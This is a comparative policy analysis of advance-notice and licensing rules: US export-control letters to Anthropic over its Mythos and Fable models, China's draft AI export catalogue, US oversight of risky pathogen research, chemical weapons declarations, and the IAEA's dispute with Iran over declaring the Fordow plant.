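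BIS can issue the letters quickly and use them to act on intelligence it would rather not publish. But they bind only the company that receives them, so a competitor with a similar product may not know that the government considers such products dangerous. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that the letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, S&P Global reports. Those departments can, however, contest a single licence application all the way to the President. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters were replacing transparent rules that apply equally to everyone.

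### The American controls on Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is informed" letter to Anthropic, an American AI developer, about its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, which was essentially Mythos 5 with safeguards for public use. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter meant that Anthropic needed a licence to export the models or give any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The EAR treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export.

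Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June the government exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick attributed the decision to BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had added more safeguards in the meantime, according to Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

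Commerce gave two legal grounds for the letter, according to Mayer Brown. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a person that they need a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

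Mayer Brown doubts several steps in this reasoning. The government had extended controls to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in a January 2025 rule that the Trump administration chose not to enforce, but it had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. The letter also covered customers who only sent requests to a model over an application programming interface (API) while the model stayed on American computers. BIS had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from all countries.

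The objection based on the advisory opinions is probably the strongest, because companies had relied on them for years and they were still on the bureau's website. Mayer Brown also cites a bill in Congress that would give BIS power over remote access, and infers that the bureau lacks that power now. The bill is weaker evidence, since legislators sometimes propose a law only to settle doubt about what existing law allows. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive struck down. The directive's withdrawal on 30 June left little for a court to stop.

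The letter came ten days after an executive order on voluntary review of models before release, and HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had given the government an early look at the model. Officials had some advance notice but no fixed waiting period in which to object. A wait might not have helped, because the reports that users could get around Fable's safeguards seem to have reached the government only after the release. But it would at least have spared customers the loss of a tool they had begun to use. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House committee that developers who bypass the voluntary process now know the bureau can restrict who gets their models. Developers that might face a worldwide shutdown have good reason to volunteer information, but they can't tell from a private letter to another company how much would be enough.

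### China's draft list and its interim register

China took a more formal route four months later. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026), a draft addition to its catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. The draft covers 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. The public could comment until 15 November.

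The announcement also required anyone exporting a technology on the draft list to register first on the ministry's website, starting immediately and continuing until the revised catalogue takes effect. The duty covers a transfer of ownership, a licence to use Chinese technology abroad, and a change that puts the technology's owner or controller in foreign hands. It also covers exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October, and the ministry can add other cases by notice. Exporters must give their own name, the recipient, the destination, the technology, its use and the expected price.

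In answers to the press that day, 商务部 (2026) cited articles 18 and 20 of the Foreign Trade Law as the basis for registration and said that exporters must judge for themselves whether they are covered. The announcement mentions no waiting period or approval, so for now the rule requires only notice. The ministries intend to ban the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the other 26. Companies that expect a ban have a reason to sell before it takes effect, and the government can at least use the register to see which ones are doing so.

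The rule on foreign control reflects a recent dispute. The magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) reports that the Chinese-built AI agent Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and that the American company Meta then agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities began investigating within two weeks of the announcement and prohibited the purchase in April 2026. Under the new register, the government would expect advance notice of such a sale if the technology was on the draft list.

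The draft would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three criteria: at least 10²⁶ computing operations, at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), or a capability ranking in the world's top ten. A developer can count operations and parameters itself. The ranking is harder to apply because a competitor's release can change which models are in the top ten, and different capability tests produce different rankings.

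Technology already in the public domain is exempt, which matters because several leading Chinese developers publish their models. 荣 gives the example of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a top-ten model with 1.6 trillion parameters that is exempt because its weights are public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which has more than two trillion parameters, is closed, so the exemption doesn't cover it. The ministry plans an automatic licence for developers that want to publish restricted technology after the catalogue takes effect. This licence would be issued more or less on filing, so it would work much like a notice.

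China's draft also treats remote access differently from the American letter. Running a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, though the ministry would grant licences automatically in lower-risk cases, such as the company's own overseas cloud. Companies could still serve customers worldwide through an API, an app or a website, because the draft does not count this as an export. A dangerous capability could therefore reach a foreign user without any notice under this rule, as long as the model itself stays in China. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) links the draft to competition with Washington, while the ministry says it is aimed at no particular country.

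## Reviewing pathogen research before it begins

American rules on risky pathogen research depend on a forecast of the experiment's result. An exporter can ask a customer what a machine tool is for, but a scientist who plans to alter a virus can't ask anyone what the altered virus will do, because the experiment is how people find out. The main disputes about the rules are over who makes the forecast and how likely a dangerous result has to be for the rules to apply.

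Most of these rules are conditions of federal funding. A university accepts them with a grant and risks losing its funding if it breaks them. The Federal Select Agent Program, by contrast, is based on a statute and a list of pathogens and toxins. A laboratory that holds a listed agent, such as Ebola virus, generally has to register with the government and accept inspections, whoever funds its work.

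### From the idea to the first experiment

On 20 July 2026, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) changed the rules for the riskiest work. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines by seven outcomes, including making a biological agent more harmful, helping it to spread or resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. The ban covers research that is intended to produce such an outcome, does produce one, or carries a "substantial risk" of producing one, if the consequences for society could be serious. Research that "could potentially" lead to one of these outcomes can still receive federal funding, but only after a review.

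Before applying for federal money, the scientist who leads the project must predict whether the proposed work will fall into either category and confirm the answer in writing. If it might, the scientist and a review committee at the institution analyse the risks and benefits before the application goes in. The committee needs at least five members with expertise in the life sciences and no conflict of interest. Another official at the institution certifies that the application is accurate and truthful.

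The funding agency checks these statements and looks for dangerous work that the applicants missed. If it wants to fund a borderline project, the scientist and the committee must write a full risk assessment and a plan for avoiding the banned outcomes. Both documents go to a single federal panel, whose members are to include specialists in microbiology, biosafety, ethics, law enforcement and national security. The panel should send the agency a recommendation within 90 calendar days where practicable, or within 30 in some emergencies and national security cases. The agency then decides whether to fund the project.

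Even with a grant, a scientist whose work involves genetically modified material usually needs approval from the institution's biosafety committee before starting. The committee mainly considers whether the laboratory can contain the organism.

### Approval first, or notice at the start

The biosafety committee works under the NIH Guidelines, which date from the 1970s. In the April 2024 version, NIH sorts experiments into six tiers.

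| Type of experiment | What the scientist needs |
|---|---|
| Giving a microbe resistance to a drug when this could make a disease harder to control | Approval from the NIH director and the committee, after at least 15 days of public comment |
| Work with genes for some of the most potent toxins | Approval from NIH's Office of Science Policy and the committee |
| Putting modified genetic material into human volunteers | Approval from the committee and every other responsible regulator |
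| Most genetic modification of disease-causing microbes, and many experiments with modified animals | Approval from the committee |
| Lower-risk work that no other tier covers, such as experiments using only harmless microbes | Notice to the committee when the experiment starts |
| Exempt work | Nothing under the Guidelines |

For the lower-risk work, the scientist files a signed registration document with a committee at their own institution when the experiment begins. The committee still reviews it, but the scientist doesn't have to wait for the answer. This is a notice-only rule, and because the notice goes to the institution's committee, the government may never see it.

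NIH also defines the start of research as "the introduction of recombinant or synthetic nucleic acid molecules into organisms, cells, or viruses". Hiring staff, ordering supplies and designing the study come before the start. Because the start is a physical event in the laboratory, a scientist can record its date in a notebook and an inspector can check it later.

NIH now proposes to abolish the tier that lets researchers give notice as they start work. Its draft replacement for the Guidelines, published for comment in August as *Request for Comment* (2026), has three tiers, all of which require approval before work begins. A single committee member could approve many lower-risk experiments, which the current rules do not allow, according to the comparison table in NIH (2026). The policy would no longer cover research on modified plants. NIH presents the draft as reducing administrative requirements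 for low-risk research. That is fair for experiments that now go to the full committee, but scientists who can currently start work the day they file would have to wait for a committee member's approval.

The old tiers still apply in December 2026. NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) planned a final policy for the autumn, but under the draft, it would not take effect until six months after publication.

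### What a study is "reasonably anticipated" to produce

Federal policy on the riskiest experiments grew out of a controversy in 2012, when two teams published work on bird flu viruses that could spread between mammals. Policies issued in 2012 and 2014 covered "dual use research of concern", research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. The policies combined a list of dangerous agents with a list of experiment types. Researchers had to identify work that might qualify. Their institutions then assessed it and wrote a plan to reduce the risk, which the funding agency approved.

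In autumn 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) identified 21 affected projects. In 2017, NIH's parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services, set up a longer-term system for reviewing such work, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

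Under the 2017 framework, funding agencies had to refer a proposal to a departmental panel if it was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A potential pandemic pathogen is one likely to spread widely among people and cause serious illness or death. It counts as enhanced if someone has increased its transmissibility or virulence. The framework excluded naturally occurring pathogens, surveillance of them, and work on producing vaccines.

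The panel could review only the proposals that the funding agency sent, so the agency's forecast determined which projects could receive outside review. At the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), a programme officer first looked for proposals that might qualify, and a committee at the institute then decided which to refer. This arrangement uses people who know the science, but it also lets an organisation that wants to fund a project decide whether anyone outside will examine it.

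GAO found that the framework gave no standard for "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people could take the phrase to mean more likely than not, and others to mean certain. Department officials accepted that the wording was subjective. NIH called the phrase well defined, but NIAID had written its own guidance telling staff to err on the side of referral. Export officials have had the same difficulty with "high probability", though an exporter can at least look for warning signs in a customer's behaviour.

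A forecaster needs a baseline as well as a probability. The hybrid coronavirus made at Boston University was less lethal to mice than the original strain but more lethal than Omicron. A researcher could therefore compare it with the original strain and say the work had enhanced nothing, while a critic could compare it with Omicron and disagree. The framework's definition refers to enhancing "a pathogen" without specifying which one to use as the baseline when an experiment combines two.

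The 2026 policy deals with the first difficulty better than its 2017 predecessor. It defines research as having "the potential" for an outcome if people with relevant expertise would generally expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that it will happen, but technically possible results that are highly unlikely don't count. This puts the threshold well below one half. Because the test is what informed colleagues would expect, a scientist's own optimism doesn't change the result. A rule based on predictions of an AI model's capabilities would need a similar standard.

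The ban applies to research with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, but the policy never defines that phrase. A scientist who sees a real but modest chance of such an outcome can't tell from the text whether the project needs a review or is ineligible for funding. The policy also doesn't specify which strain to use as the baseline.

### The record of the 2017 framework

By September 2022 the departmental panel had reviewed three proposals, all of which concerned influenza and came from NIAID. Two were projects the government had funded in 2013 and then halted in the 2014 pause, and the panel allowed both to continue in 2018. The framework had therefore produced only one review of new work in almost five years. The panel found that proposal acceptable with extra safeguards, and NIH funded it after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced pathogen.

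Such a small number doesn't show that funders missed dangerous proposals, because such research may be rare. Officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told GAO that their agency had received no funding requests for it. The 2014 pause had affected seven times as many projects, but it defined the covered research differently. Scientists who expected a long federal review may also have stopped proposing such work. The one new proposal is modest evidence that a review can change an experiment as well as approve or block it.

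Critics judge the panel more harshly. Reason (2025) notes that it reviewed only a handful of experiments, allowed almost all of them, and never vetted coronavirus research that NIAID had helped to fund at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH maintained that this research did not meet the definition, and the panel had no power to call in the proposal and decide for itself.

GAO could not judge whether the panel had the right expertise, because the department kept the panel's membership confidential. Officials said staff had received threats over their perceived involvement in gain-of-function research. GAO accepted the need to protect people but thought the department could publish the members' qualifications and explain how they applied the review criteria. The panel's advice did not bind the agency that wanted to fund the work. Under the 2026 policy, the new panel must disclose its members'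 names and report publicly every year, but it too can only make recommendations.

### A ban, a pause and a panel still to come

In May 2024 the government issued a single policy covering both dual-use research and enhanced pathogens, meant to clarify which experiments needed department-level review. Universities had a year to prepare. In May 2025, just as the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement within 120 days and suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety practitioners judged the policy, describe it as introduced and then quickly rescinded. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* points out that the order's list of outcomes resembled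 the one in the older dual-use policies, which left it unclear whether dual-use research and enhanced pathogens would remain separate categories.

The replacement policy took more than fourteen months. It supersedes the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 and covers every kind of biological agent, whereas the dual-use policies relied on a list. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects flagged in 2025 nonetheless remain suspended until agencies have issued their guidance and the federal panel exists. The panel was due by 18 October 2026. One passage of the policy gave agencies until 17 November to publish their guidance, while another gave them until 16 January 2027.

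Neither the panel nor the guidance appears to have been announced by early December. For now, the funding ban and the suspension remain in effect, and borderline projects have no working approval process. The select agent rules and the NIH Guidelines apply as before.

Scientists object to both the scope of the policy and the delay. The Chinese magazine article *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (科技导报, 2026) reports that Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to chill all research on infectious disease. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long argued for stricter oversight, but he finds the text so uncertain that it could prove either too lax or too strict. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) also reports that some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate the rules. Others worry that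 the limits will leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak, according to Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026).

The paused projects support part of this criticism. 科技导报 counts 40, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the halted work concerned antibodies and had no direct connection with a pathogen. A system aimed at pandemics is probably too broad if half of the projects it pauses relate to tuberculosis, although drug-resistant tuberculosis is dangerous enough to justify reviewing some of them.

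ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by the health department's preparedness agency, gives the government's reply. It says that the policy turns several complex and subjective rules into one clear standard, and that the government does not intend to impede basic or applied research or prohibit the development of essential medical products. It is reasonable to call the standard single, since scientists previously had to work through overlapping policies, but hard to call it clear while "substantial risk" has no definition. Elsewhere, the policy says that some research will help to develop medical treatments and that this benefit should be weighed against the harm, but it does not explain how a benefit could justify research that it bans outright.

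A 90-day review would add little delay, since scientists already wait months for a grant decision. The suspension has delayed projects flagged in spring 2025 far longer, by about a year and a half so far. When a government requires approval but has not appointed anyone to grant it, it has in practice banned the activity, including safe projects that a reviewer would have approved.

### When the result is worse than the forecast

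A review before funding can cover only what the applicant expects. Under the 2017 framework, the duty to report surprises depended largely on the terms of each grant. Officials told GAO only that they "may require" a funding agency to notify them if approved work had unexpected outcomes.

A grant for coronavirus research shows how such a duty can fail. NIH had funded EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that worked with the Wuhan institute, on condition that it report immediately if an altered virus grew far better than its parent strain. In October 2021 a senior NIH official told Congress that mice in one experiment had unexpectedly become sicker and that EcoHealth had not reported this immediately. EcoHealth answered that it had included the data in a 2018 progress report. They disagreed about whether a routine report satisfied the duty to report immediately.

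The 2026 policy leaves less room for that argument. Scientists must keep evaluating their work as it proceeds. If they find that a project could lead to one of the seven outcomes, they should stop, analyse the risk with the institution's committee and inform the funder. If it may meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop immediately and notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours. They must also tell the funder when the aims, key staff or institutions change, which helps cover experiments that a scientist thinks of after winning the grant.

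Failing to "recognize and report" such research can lead to the loss of current funding and up to five years without federal money for the life sciences. The requirement to recognize it is severe, because a scientist could lose funding over a result whose significance became clear only in hindsight. But reporting a result may also end the project's government funding. A researcher with an ambiguous result therefore has a reason to report it, but also a reason to avoid examining it closely. For laboratory accidents, NIH's draft biosafety policy is meant to ease a similar conflict by creating a confidential national database of near misses. NIH would not use these voluntary reports against an institution unless someone had been infected or an organism had escaped.

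One way the government can find scientists who should have declared dangerous work is through random audits. The federal panel may audit up to 25 per cent of the statements in which applicants said their work was not dangerous. These audits matter more than checks on declared projects, because a false or careless statement keeps a proposal away from reviewers. The policy permits the audits but doesn't require them, so their use will depend largely on the panel's staff and budget.

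Grant agreements must also say that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. This exposes recipients to the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses from anyone who obtained money by deceit and lets insiders sue on its behalf. Insiders may be a more effective check than auditors a year later, because someone such as a laboratory technician may already know that a statement was false.

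### Work without a federal grant

A federal advisory board recommended in 2016 that oversight apply regardless of who funds the research. Ten years later, the White House still says it needs a new statute to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research, and it has assigned a working group to explore options for privately funded work. Laboratories that take no federal money are "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. If they do not, the only consequence is that they may find it harder to get federal grants or contracts later.

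The rules also cover some privately funded work at institutions that take federal money. If NIH supports an institution's research with modified genetic material, the NIH Guidelines apply to all such research there. The Boston University experiment therefore needed the biosafety committee's approval regardless of who paid for it. That approval did not involve sending the plan to NIH, and it did not settle whether the university had to notify its funder.

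Under the 2026 policy, an institution with federal life-science funding must now report potentially dangerous research that it pays for in other ways, but only once a year. An experiment could therefore be over before the report is due. Requiring an institution to report such projects before they start would add little work, since it has to identify them anyway.

The select agent list fills part of the gap because it applies to companies as well as universities. But a list works badly for a new disease. Officials told GAO that adding the virus behind COVID-19 would have burdened hospitals and testing laboratories with inspections and paperwork during the pandemic. The law lets the department waive those duties for at most 60 days in an emergency, so it could hardly list the virus that most needed oversight.

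In Great Britain, the duty to give notice does not depend on who funds the research. Under the Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014, any university, charity, company or other party that wants to work with modified microbes in a laboratory must first notify the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator. Failing to do so is a criminal offence. The regulations implement the EU's directive on modified microbes, including its mix of notice and written consent. A laboratory must also inform the regulator if new information significantly changes the risk.

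The British rule still relies on a forecast, because the laboratory itself assesses the risk and assigns the class. It also focuses on safety and containment, and would be poorly suited to judging whether someone could misuse the published results. Its advantage is that it applies regardless of funding. A privately funded company must notify the regulator before making a modified virus, whereas an American company with no federal funding does not have to give notice under either the 2026 policy or the NIH Guidelines.

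## Declaring chemical and nuclear plans to inspectors

Inspectors can check a chemical plant or nuclear site against its declared plans more easily than they can check a virus experiment, because the work needs tanks, pipes and raw materials that they can count. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention and nuclear safeguards, governments declare what they plan to do and international inspectors visit the sites. US law on new industrial chemicals relies more on paperwork, requiring a company to file one notice before it manufactures a chemical and another after it starts.

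### Next year's chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons but lets industry use many of the chemicals that could go into them. It sorts these chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the inspections. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have served as weapons or easily could, such as the nerve agent sarin, and that have few or no peaceful uses, according to the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk.

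Governments must submit the declarations, so each government needs a domestic law requiring its companies to report to it first. The deadlines below come from the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly amount that makes a site declarable | Any, except in laboratories making under 100 g for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes | Over 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Over 30 tonnes |
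| Forecast for the coming year | 90 days before the year begins | 60 days before | 60 days before |
| Later changes | 180 days before a change to the declared facility | 5 days before an added activity | 5 days before an added activity |
| Report on the past year | 90 days after it ends | 90 days after | 90 days after |

The forecast for Schedule 2 chemicals reaches the OPCW by early November. It gives the amount of each chemical that each plant expects to make, process or consume, the periods when it will do so, and the purpose. A site is covered if it expects to pass the threshold next year or passed it in any of the previous three years. The second test is useful because past production is harder for a company to deny than plans.

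If a plant accepts an unexpected order after the November forecast, its government must declare the extra work at least five days before it starts. Five days leaves little time to prepare, and a company could omit a doubtful order from the yearly forecast and add it later with little consequence. But the late notice keeps the record complete, and inspectors depend on that record more than on the warning. In 2024, BIS proposed a six-month forecast for AI training with a similar purpose.

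An authority that changes its list midway through a forecast year creates extra work for itself and for the governments that declare to it. When new chemicals were added to Schedule 1 in June 2020, the OPCW had to publish a table of the declarations and amendments that governments would have to submit (OPCW, 2020).

### Comparing the plant with the forecast

Sites that handle about ten times the declaration threshold for Schedule 2 chemicals are open to routine inspection. The OPCW chooses sites so that nobody can predict when one will be inspected. It gives the government at least 48 hours' notice and may inspect the same site at most twice a year. A visit normally lasts no more than 96 hours. Inspectors read the plant's records to see whether production matches the declarations and take samples to look for undeclared scheduled chemicals.

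A plant can make less than it forecast without breaking any rule, but the forecast commits the government to an account of the plant before the inspectors arrive. If a site declared 20 tonnes for a pesticide and its records show 30, the inspectors know to ask about the difference. According to DESNZ, the energy department that handles these inspections in the UK, the process is also meant to deter anyone who intends to break the treaty.

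Routine inspections cover only declared sites, so an honest-looking forecast from one plant is little evidence that there isn't a secret plant elsewhere. Trade figures help a little because each state reports its yearly imports and exports of Schedule 2 chemicals by country. An exporter's total can expose a buyer who declared nothing, although differences in bookkeeping can also produce a mismatch. A state that suspects a hidden plant can request a challenge inspection.

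Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the sending and receiving states must both notify the OPCW at least 30 days before transferring a Schedule 1 chemical, and the receiver may not pass it on to a third state. The OPCW can compare the two governments' notices of the same shipment. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Advance notification and annual report of all exports and imports* applies the duty to any quantity. American companies must notify BIS 45 days ahead, which gives it about two weeks to pass the notice on to the OPCW.

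The thirty-day notice requirement caused trouble for transfers of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that laboratories use in trace amounts to test for poisoning. States may now send up to 5 milligrams for medical or diagnostic purposes if they give notice by the time of the transfer. This is a good way to allow urgent, harmless transfers without creating a loophole for others, because the exception is limited to one chemical, a fixed maximum amount and one kind of use, and still requires notice.

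### From 180 days to the decision to build

States without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty agree to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting nuclear material to bombs. These checks are called safeguards. The IAEA needs design information, such as a plant's layout and capacity, to decide where to put cameras and seals and where to measure the material.

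A safeguards agreement sets out the duty in general terms. Iran's requires design information "as early as possible" before nuclear material enters a new facility. More detailed documents, called Subsidiary Arrangements, set a specific deadline. Under their original Code 3.1, a state normally had to send the information at least 180 days before the facility was due to receive nuclear material.

A plant may be almost complete by the time a state gives the IAEA 180 days' notice. Acton (2009), in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility*, explains that this did not give the agency enough time to prepare. The IAEA's governing Board changed the rule in 1992. The modified Code 3.1 requires a state to send preliminary design information as soon as it has decided to construct a facility or to authorise construction, "whichever is earlier", and to send more as the design develops.

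The earlier trigger also makes undeclared construction evidence of a breach, because the modified code requires a state to report a plant before building starts. Under the 180-day rule, a state could legally build an enrichment plant in secret for years and declare it near the end, so a satellite photograph of the construction was no evidence of a violation. This change is probably a greater benefit than the extra time to prepare, since an authority can sometimes speed up its own preparations but can't treat secrecy as suspicious when the rules allow it.

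States that apply the Additional Protocol, a separate agreement that the IAEA introduced in 1997, must declare their general plans for developing the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years, including research. They declare these plans once the appropriate authorities have approved them, and update the declaration every year. General plans don't direct inspectors to a particular building, but inspectors can ask why a country is buying equipment or doing research that doesn't fit the plans. Officials don't have to declare every idea under discussion, but a government can delay the declaration by delaying formal approval.

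### The plant at Fordow

Iran accepted the modified Code 3.1 in a letter of 26 February 2003, soon after outsiders discovered its secret enrichment plant at Natanz. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that reactors and bombs need. On 29 March 2007 Iran wrote that it was suspending the modified code and returning to the 180-day rule. A government spokesman quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran* linked the move to new UN sanctions and said it would last until the Security Council returned Iran's case to the IAEA. The IAEA asked Iran the next day to reconsider.

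On 21 September 2009 Iran informed the IAEA that it was building another enrichment plant, Fordow, near Qom. Four days later, during the G20 summit in Pittsburgh, President Barack Obama held a hastily arranged news conference about it (Sahimi, 2009, *Has Iran Violated Its Nuclear Safeguards Obligations?*). Inspectors entered the plant on 26 October. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) reports that it was at an advanced stage of construction and had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The pipes and mounting pads were in place, but the centrifuges were not. The inspectors found that the plant matched the design information Iran had just supplied.

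The dispute was over when Iran had decided to build the enrichment plant. Iran said it made the decision in the second half of 2007. It said it had prepared shelters for various organisations because of growing threats of military attack, and that its atomic energy organisation had then asked for one so that enrichment could continue if Natanz were bombed. Construction followed, and Iran expected to start up the plant in 2011.

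The IAEA had satellite images of construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Several governments had also given it design details and alleged that design work began in 2006. An American official claimed that construction had started before Iran dropped the modified code, "with the intent that it be secret", according to Global Issues' *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009).

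The two possible dates had different legal consequences only if Iran was free to change the rule in 2007.

| If Iran decided in | On Iran's view of the rule | On the IAEA's view |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | The modified code applied, so the notice was about three years late | The same |
| Late 2007 | The 180-day rule applied, so the notice came in good time for a 2011 start | The modified code still applied, so the notice was about two years late |

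The IAEA concluded that, even if the date Iran gave was correct, Iran's failure to report Fordow until September 2009 was inconsistent with its obligations under the Subsidiary Arrangements.

### Could Iran go back to the old rule?

Iran said that its parliament had never ratified the modified code. Acton replies that Iran had not asked parliament to ratify the original arrangements either, and that it regularly changed other arrangements without a vote, for example as the Natanz plant grew. Iran later made a different argument. The *Communication dated 14 December 2012* (2012) from Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA states that Iran had applied the modified code voluntarily, suspended it because of Security Council resolutions it considered illegal, and was meeting its obligations under the earlier version.

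The IAEA answered that Article 39 of Iran's safeguards agreement requires both sides to agree to any change in the Subsidiary Arrangements, and that the agreement has no procedure for suspending them. This is the stronger argument, because a party cannot plan around an arrangement that the other can cancel by letter. But Persbo (2010), in *Acton vs Joyner*, reports that Dan Joyner, a specialist in international law, thought the arrangements might not be legally binding at all. Persbo himself saw them as part of the agreement, which would make little sense without them, though he still called it debatable whether Iran had met its obligations.

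The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009), given six months before Iran revealed Fordow, addressed Iran's failure to declare a power plant planned at Darkhovin. Iran had breached the Subsidiary Arrangements. But because the IAEA had for some 22 years accepted the 180-day rule as satisfying the main agreement, the adviser found it "difficult to conclude" that Iran's return to that rule broke the agreement itself. A notice rule can avoid this problem if the main law specifies what triggers the duty to notify and the annex covers only the form and the filing address.

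The Security Council ordered Iran to apply the modified code in resolution 1929 of 2010 (IAEA, 2011). Iran rejected the resolution as illegal. It later applied the code for a period, but the two sides still disagree. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran stopped again in February 2021 and is the only state with both significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force that doesn't follow the code.

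### Finding the date of a decision

Iran did not give the IAEA a clear answer about the date in the months after the inspection. In November 2009 the IAEA's Board asked Iran to explain the chronology of the plant's design and construction, in a resolution that Informed Comment (2009) reprinted. Iran replied in December that it had selected the location in the second half of 2007, which dated only the choice of site. The IAEA then asked when Iran had decided to have a third enrichment plant at all, according to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2010).

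A large project involves many decisions, and whoever has to report it can treat the latest one as the trigger for reporting. The planners may want a plant, commission a design, dig a tunnel, choose the tunnel for the plant and approve the budget in almost any order. The modified code refers to the decisions to construct and to authorise construction, but it doesn't specify which document proves that either was made.

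The evidence from outside Iran was suggestive but incomplete. Satellites could show digging at Fordow but not its purpose, and an early start fits both Iran's account about shelters and the American account. The secret design information was better evidence because it matched the finished plant, but the match shows only that the informants knew the design, not that it existed in 2006. The IAEA asked for the original engineering drawings and for access to the project manager and the companies that had worked on the plant, but Iran had not granted this by February 2010. Dated drawings, contracts and contractors' memories would have been the best evidence, so a rule that requires notice once a decision is made should also give the authority a right to see the documents and interview the contractors.

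Darkhovin was much easier because Iranian officials had publicly announced that they would build a power plant there. The IAEA could treat the decision as a fact and ask for the design in December 2007. It received the design in September 2009, before construction was due to begin in 2011. But a public announcement doesn't always establish that a decision has been made. When Iran announced in late 2009 that it would build ten more enrichment plants, the IAEA asked whether Iran had actually decided to do so. Iran answered that it would provide the required information "if necessary".

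Iran was careful about the word "decision" in other replies too. The IAEA asked Iran to confirm that it had not decided to build any other undeclared facility. Iran promised to report the "existence" of any other facility in accordance with its safeguards agreement. That promise does not cover a plant that Iran has approved but not started building.

### When a declared plan changes

Iran's agreement also requires notice of a relevant change to an existing plant, early enough for the IAEA to adjust its safeguards. In February 2010 Iran decided to enrich uranium to almost 20 per cent at a pilot plant at Natanz, which it had declared for less than 5 per cent. The IAEA received the revised design information on 8 February. The next day it asked Iran not to begin until extra safeguards were in place, but Iran started that evening, and inspectors found out when they arrived on the 10th. A duty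 to notify "sufficiently in advance" leaves both sides to decide what is sufficient. A fixed notice period would have been easier to enforce, although Iran might not have complied with that either.

On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. IAEA inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning and the visit never took place. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the IAEA still didn't know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, although it had offered to examine the design information in Tehran instead of visiting the plant.

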